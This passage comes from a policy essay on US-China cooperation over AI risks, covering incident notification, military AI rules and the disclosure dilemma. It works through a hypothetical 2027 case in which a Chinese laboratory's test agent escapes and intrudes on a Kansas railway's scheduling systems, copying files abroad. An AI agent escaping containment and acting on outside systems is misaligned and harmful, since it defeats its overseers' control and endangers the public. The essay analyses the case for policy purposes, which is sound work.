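Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce the risks of its own systems for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two would exchange methods and explain their rules. He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably not achievable for now. He would also refuse to trade safety measures for looser chip controls, because a government that adopts a safeguard as a concession won't put much effort into it.

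MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) of the Brookings Institution make a similar proposal in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want technical experts to meet often, without negotiating, to share ways of testing for a short list of dangers. They also suggest that each side might promise to contact the other between meetings when something urgent happens, which is the closest their proposal comes to notification. They base their warning about staffing on the Geneva talks of May 2024, when the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

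Besides a line of communication and shared definitions, the Center for American Progress wanted the talks to include a working group on slowing AI development if a genuine security threat appeared. It acknowledged that phone lines between the United States and China have a mixed record, and that critics doubt anyone could monitor or enforce cooperation with China.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, doubts that exchanges alone would be enough. MacCarthy and Schonander report that he wants agreements that put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities, while Washington keeps tightening its chip controls. They think this treats the dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and that the two governments are not ready for one.

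The critics are right that none of these exchanges would expose an omission. A Chinese ministry could attend every meeting, share useful test methods and still say nothing about an escaped agent. But McGuire's constraints would need checking too, so they don't avoid the problem.

He also believes that tighter export controls need not prevent cooperation on safety, whereas Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions just before a dialogue. The November summit slightly supports McGuire's view. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips on 16 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, and Xi still met Trump three days later. The suspension of the maritime talks in 2022 is evidence against it. China may tolerate a trade restriction more easily than a challenge over Taiwan,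 in which case the topic of a dispute matters more than its timing.

### Rules for military AI

The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the summit covers who decides to launch a major operation, but not a patrol drone that goes wrong without a human decision. The closest model for that case is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which forbids crews from simulating attacks by aiming their weapons at the other side's ships.

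In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an equivalent agreement for autonomous systems. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a project to draft rules and confidence-building measures for uncrewed craft over the next 5 to 15 years, mainly in the air and at sea. Such rules could settle how close a drone may come to a crewed ship, how it shows that it has no crew, and whom to call if the drone stops responding. The 2016 seizure shows why they should also cover ownership, since the American drone had nobody on board to object and the Chinese ship stopped answering the radio.

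Godek and Elmgren propose adapting existing defence channels, including the maritime talks and the Defense Telephone Link, to military AI and adding a joint review after each incident. A review would be useful for encounters that both sides witnessed. It could also reveal a false excuse. A government that ordered a drone to harass a ship might blame the software, but a second identical malfunction would be hard to explain. A review would not help with an accident at an inland test range, because the other side would not know the accident had happened.

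### Why a government may keep proof to itself

A government that discovers a concealed incident may have good reason to stay silent about it. In "The Disclosure Dilemma" (2019), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that states often want to expose another state's violation but hold back because the proof would reveal how they got it. If Washington published an intercepted call between a laboratory and a ministry, both would change their phones, and a colleague suspected of helping might be arrested.

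Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can ease the dilemma if it can receive secret evidence, check it and act on it without publishing it. They found that after the International Atomic Energy Agency strengthened its protection of intelligence in the 1990s, governments shared more intelligence with it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. In February 1993, for instance, American officials showed its governing board satellite photographs of North Korean sites in a closed session. Carnegie and Carson also warn that the arrangement gives influence to the states that supply the intelligence. For AI, such an organisation could help Washington convince allies, but it would be less useful for confronting Beijing, the one government that must not learn the source.

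The dilemma may explain why the United States long stayed silent about a Soviet nuclear accident. On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant near Kyshtym in the Urals, after its cooling had failed. The fallout spread over a strip about 300 kilometres long, all of it in the Soviet Union. Over the next two years the authorities moved more than 10,000 people away, many without an explanation.

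The CIA reportedly knew about the accident by 1959, when an informant described food shops closing in a nearby town, but it said nothing in public. In 1976 Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in Britain, mentioned the disaster in *New Scientist*, assuming that Western experts had already heard of it. The head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The following year the CIA released documents under freedom of information law showing that it had known. Moscow admitted the accident in 1989.

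Nobody has established why the agency kept quiet. Critics of nuclear power suspected that it wanted to spare the American industry embarrassment. It may also have been protecting its informants and its secret flights over the Urals, which became public only when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 spy plane there in May 1960. No treaty obliged the Soviet Union to report the accident, so Washington could not have accused it of a breach. Publicity might still have brought earlier help to villagers who stayed on contaminated land for months.

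This silence weakens the penalty for concealment. Suppose American intelligence discovers half of China's unreported incidents but Washington raises only one in ten of those. A Chinese official who concealed an incident would then face a 5 per cent chance of any consequence. Under the earlier reporting rule, a government that needs a 27 per cent chance of discovery before it reports would stay silent, even if American intelligence discovered every incident. Raising a case privately also counts as a consequence, so Washington can restore some of the penalty without publishing anything.

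### A suspected incident, from the first evidence to the response

Suppose the channel is open in 2027 and each government has the right to ask about a specific event. On Monday 1 March, a freight railway in Kansas finds an intruder in the computers that schedule its trains. The intruder has been there since 22 February and has delayed 40 trains, but nobody has been hurt. It carried out about 9,000 actions from short-lived rented machines, which suggests it is an AI agent, and it copied files to an account with a storage company in Singapore. Beijing has sent no notification.

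The railway wants to wipe its machines and get the trains moving. Investigators first copy the disks and lodge a digital fingerprint of each copy with a court, so that Washington can later show it did not alter them. American law lets the government require a cloud company to keep its existing records for 90 days while officials seek a court order, and Washington asks Singapore for similar help. The same day, it sends other railways the signs they need to recognise the intruder, without naming a country. This has almost no downside, and it gives investigators time because the warning doesn't depend on knowing who was responsible.

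The investigators then look for a second source. The storage company reports that the customer gave a phone number registered to a laboratory in Hangzhou, but a criminal running a downloaded copy of the laboratory's open-weight model could have entered that number. The investigators start with even odds that the laboratory's own agent was responsible. They judge the phone number three times as likely to appear if it was, which raises the probability to 75 per cent. An intelligence agency then finds a call from 24 February in which a laboratory employee tells a provincial official that a test agent got out. If such a call is six times as likely when the laboratory's agent is responsible, the odds rise to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95 per cent.

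This multiplication is valid only if the phone number and the call are independent. Someone who planted the number might also have staged the call. Likewise, reports from two agencies that rely on the same informant count as one source.

On Thursday 4 March Washington sends a written question to a named contact, as Xiao recommends. It gives the date, the railway's network and the storage account, but does not mention the call, and asks for help identifying the operator. American officials keep the question away from the trade negotiators and the press. Washington also asks Beijing to make sure Chinese laboratories keep their records from late February. That request could prompt a dishonest laboratory to delete them, but deletion would be much riskier for the laboratory if it had already sent fingerprints of its logs.

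On Sunday Beijing replies that it has found no link. Washington asks it to check with provincial offices too, and names every province with a large laboratory to avoid revealing the call. A week later Beijing repeats that no office knows of any link.

Washington now has to judge whether the other government does not know about the incident, is still deciding what to say, or is concealing it. It must also consider that it may be wrong about the laboratory's involvement. Its analysts estimate how likely each denial would be under each explanation. They put the chance that a government concealing the incident would deny it at 80% on both occasions. For a government that knows nothing, they put the chance at 60% at first, but only 20% after it has really asked the provinces, because the provincial official would have told it. A government still deciding what to say would usually reply that it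 was still looking, so they put its chance of a denial at 20% the first time and 10% the second. If the laboratory had nothing to do with the intrusion, they put the chance of a denial at 90%.

| Explanation | Before the first reply | After the first denial | After the second denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The laboratory was not responsible | 5% | 8% | 18% |
| It was, and Beijing does not know | 45% | 50% | 24% |
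| Beijing knows and is still deciding | 30% | 11% | 3% |
| Beijing knows and is concealing it | 20% | 30% | 56% |

The denials make concealment more likely, but they also more than triple the chance that Washington suspects the wrong laboratory. The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the analysts had begun with concealment at 10 per cent and ignorance at 55 per cent, they would have ended with concealment at 36 per cent.

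If Beijing had asked how to search the laboratory's logs, the most likely explanation would have been ignorance, and the best response technical help. If it had sent partial answers that became more complete, Washington could have pressed for a date and waited, because checking takes time. OpenAI took about four weeks to check its findings before it told Australia about the Medicare breach.

An accusation could go badly wrong, as one did in 1993, when American officials claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship waited for weeks in the waters around the Gulf until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port, with American advisers present, and found no such chemicals. The United States refused to apologise, saying it had acted in good faith on its intelligence. A similar mistake over AI might close the channel between the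 two governments, and it would let the real intruder escape.

Saying nothing is also risky, because Beijing would learn that it can conceal an incident without consequences, and Washington would hear of fewer incidents in future. If the story came out later, as it did with Kyshtym, Congress and the railway would ask why officials had kept quiet.

The two costs can go into one rule. Let p be the chance of concealment, N the harm of letting a real concealment pass, F the harm of accusing a government that concealed nothing, and S the value of any source that the response would expose. Washington loses S whether it is right or wrong, so it should respond only if

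p > (F + S) / (F + N)

Suppose N is 10, in arbitrary units, and every response would undo all of that harm. The second assumption favors the milder responses.

| Response | F | S | Chance of concealment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private protest by a senior official | 5 | 0 | 33% |
| Suspending the exchange of test methods | 15 | 0 | 60% |
| Public accusation without the call | 40 | 0 | 80% |
| Public accusation with the call | 40 | 5 | 90% |

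At 56 per cent confidence, only the private protest is justified. It is still justified with the lower starting figure, but by a small margin. If the intelligence source were worth 10 or more, exposing it over this incident would not be justified even with complete certainty.

In the protest, the American ambassador tells a senior Chinese official that Washington does not accept the answer, but does not explain why. He gives Beijing two weeks to correct it and promises to treat a correction as a late notification, with the same protection from penalties as a normal one. Beijing can then blame a slow provincial office, which might be true. If Beijing corrects the answer, technical staff from both sides can review how the agent got out and why the report stopped in the province.

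If the intruder had caused a derailment that killed ten people, with N at 100, a public accusation would need only a 29 per cent chance of concealment if it left out the call, and about 32 per cent if it revealed it. The same evidence would then justify either accusation, although Washington would still have a 44 per cent chance of being wrong about the concealment. If the intruder is out of the network and the other railways have been warned, spending a few more weeks looking for a third source would do little harm by comparison.
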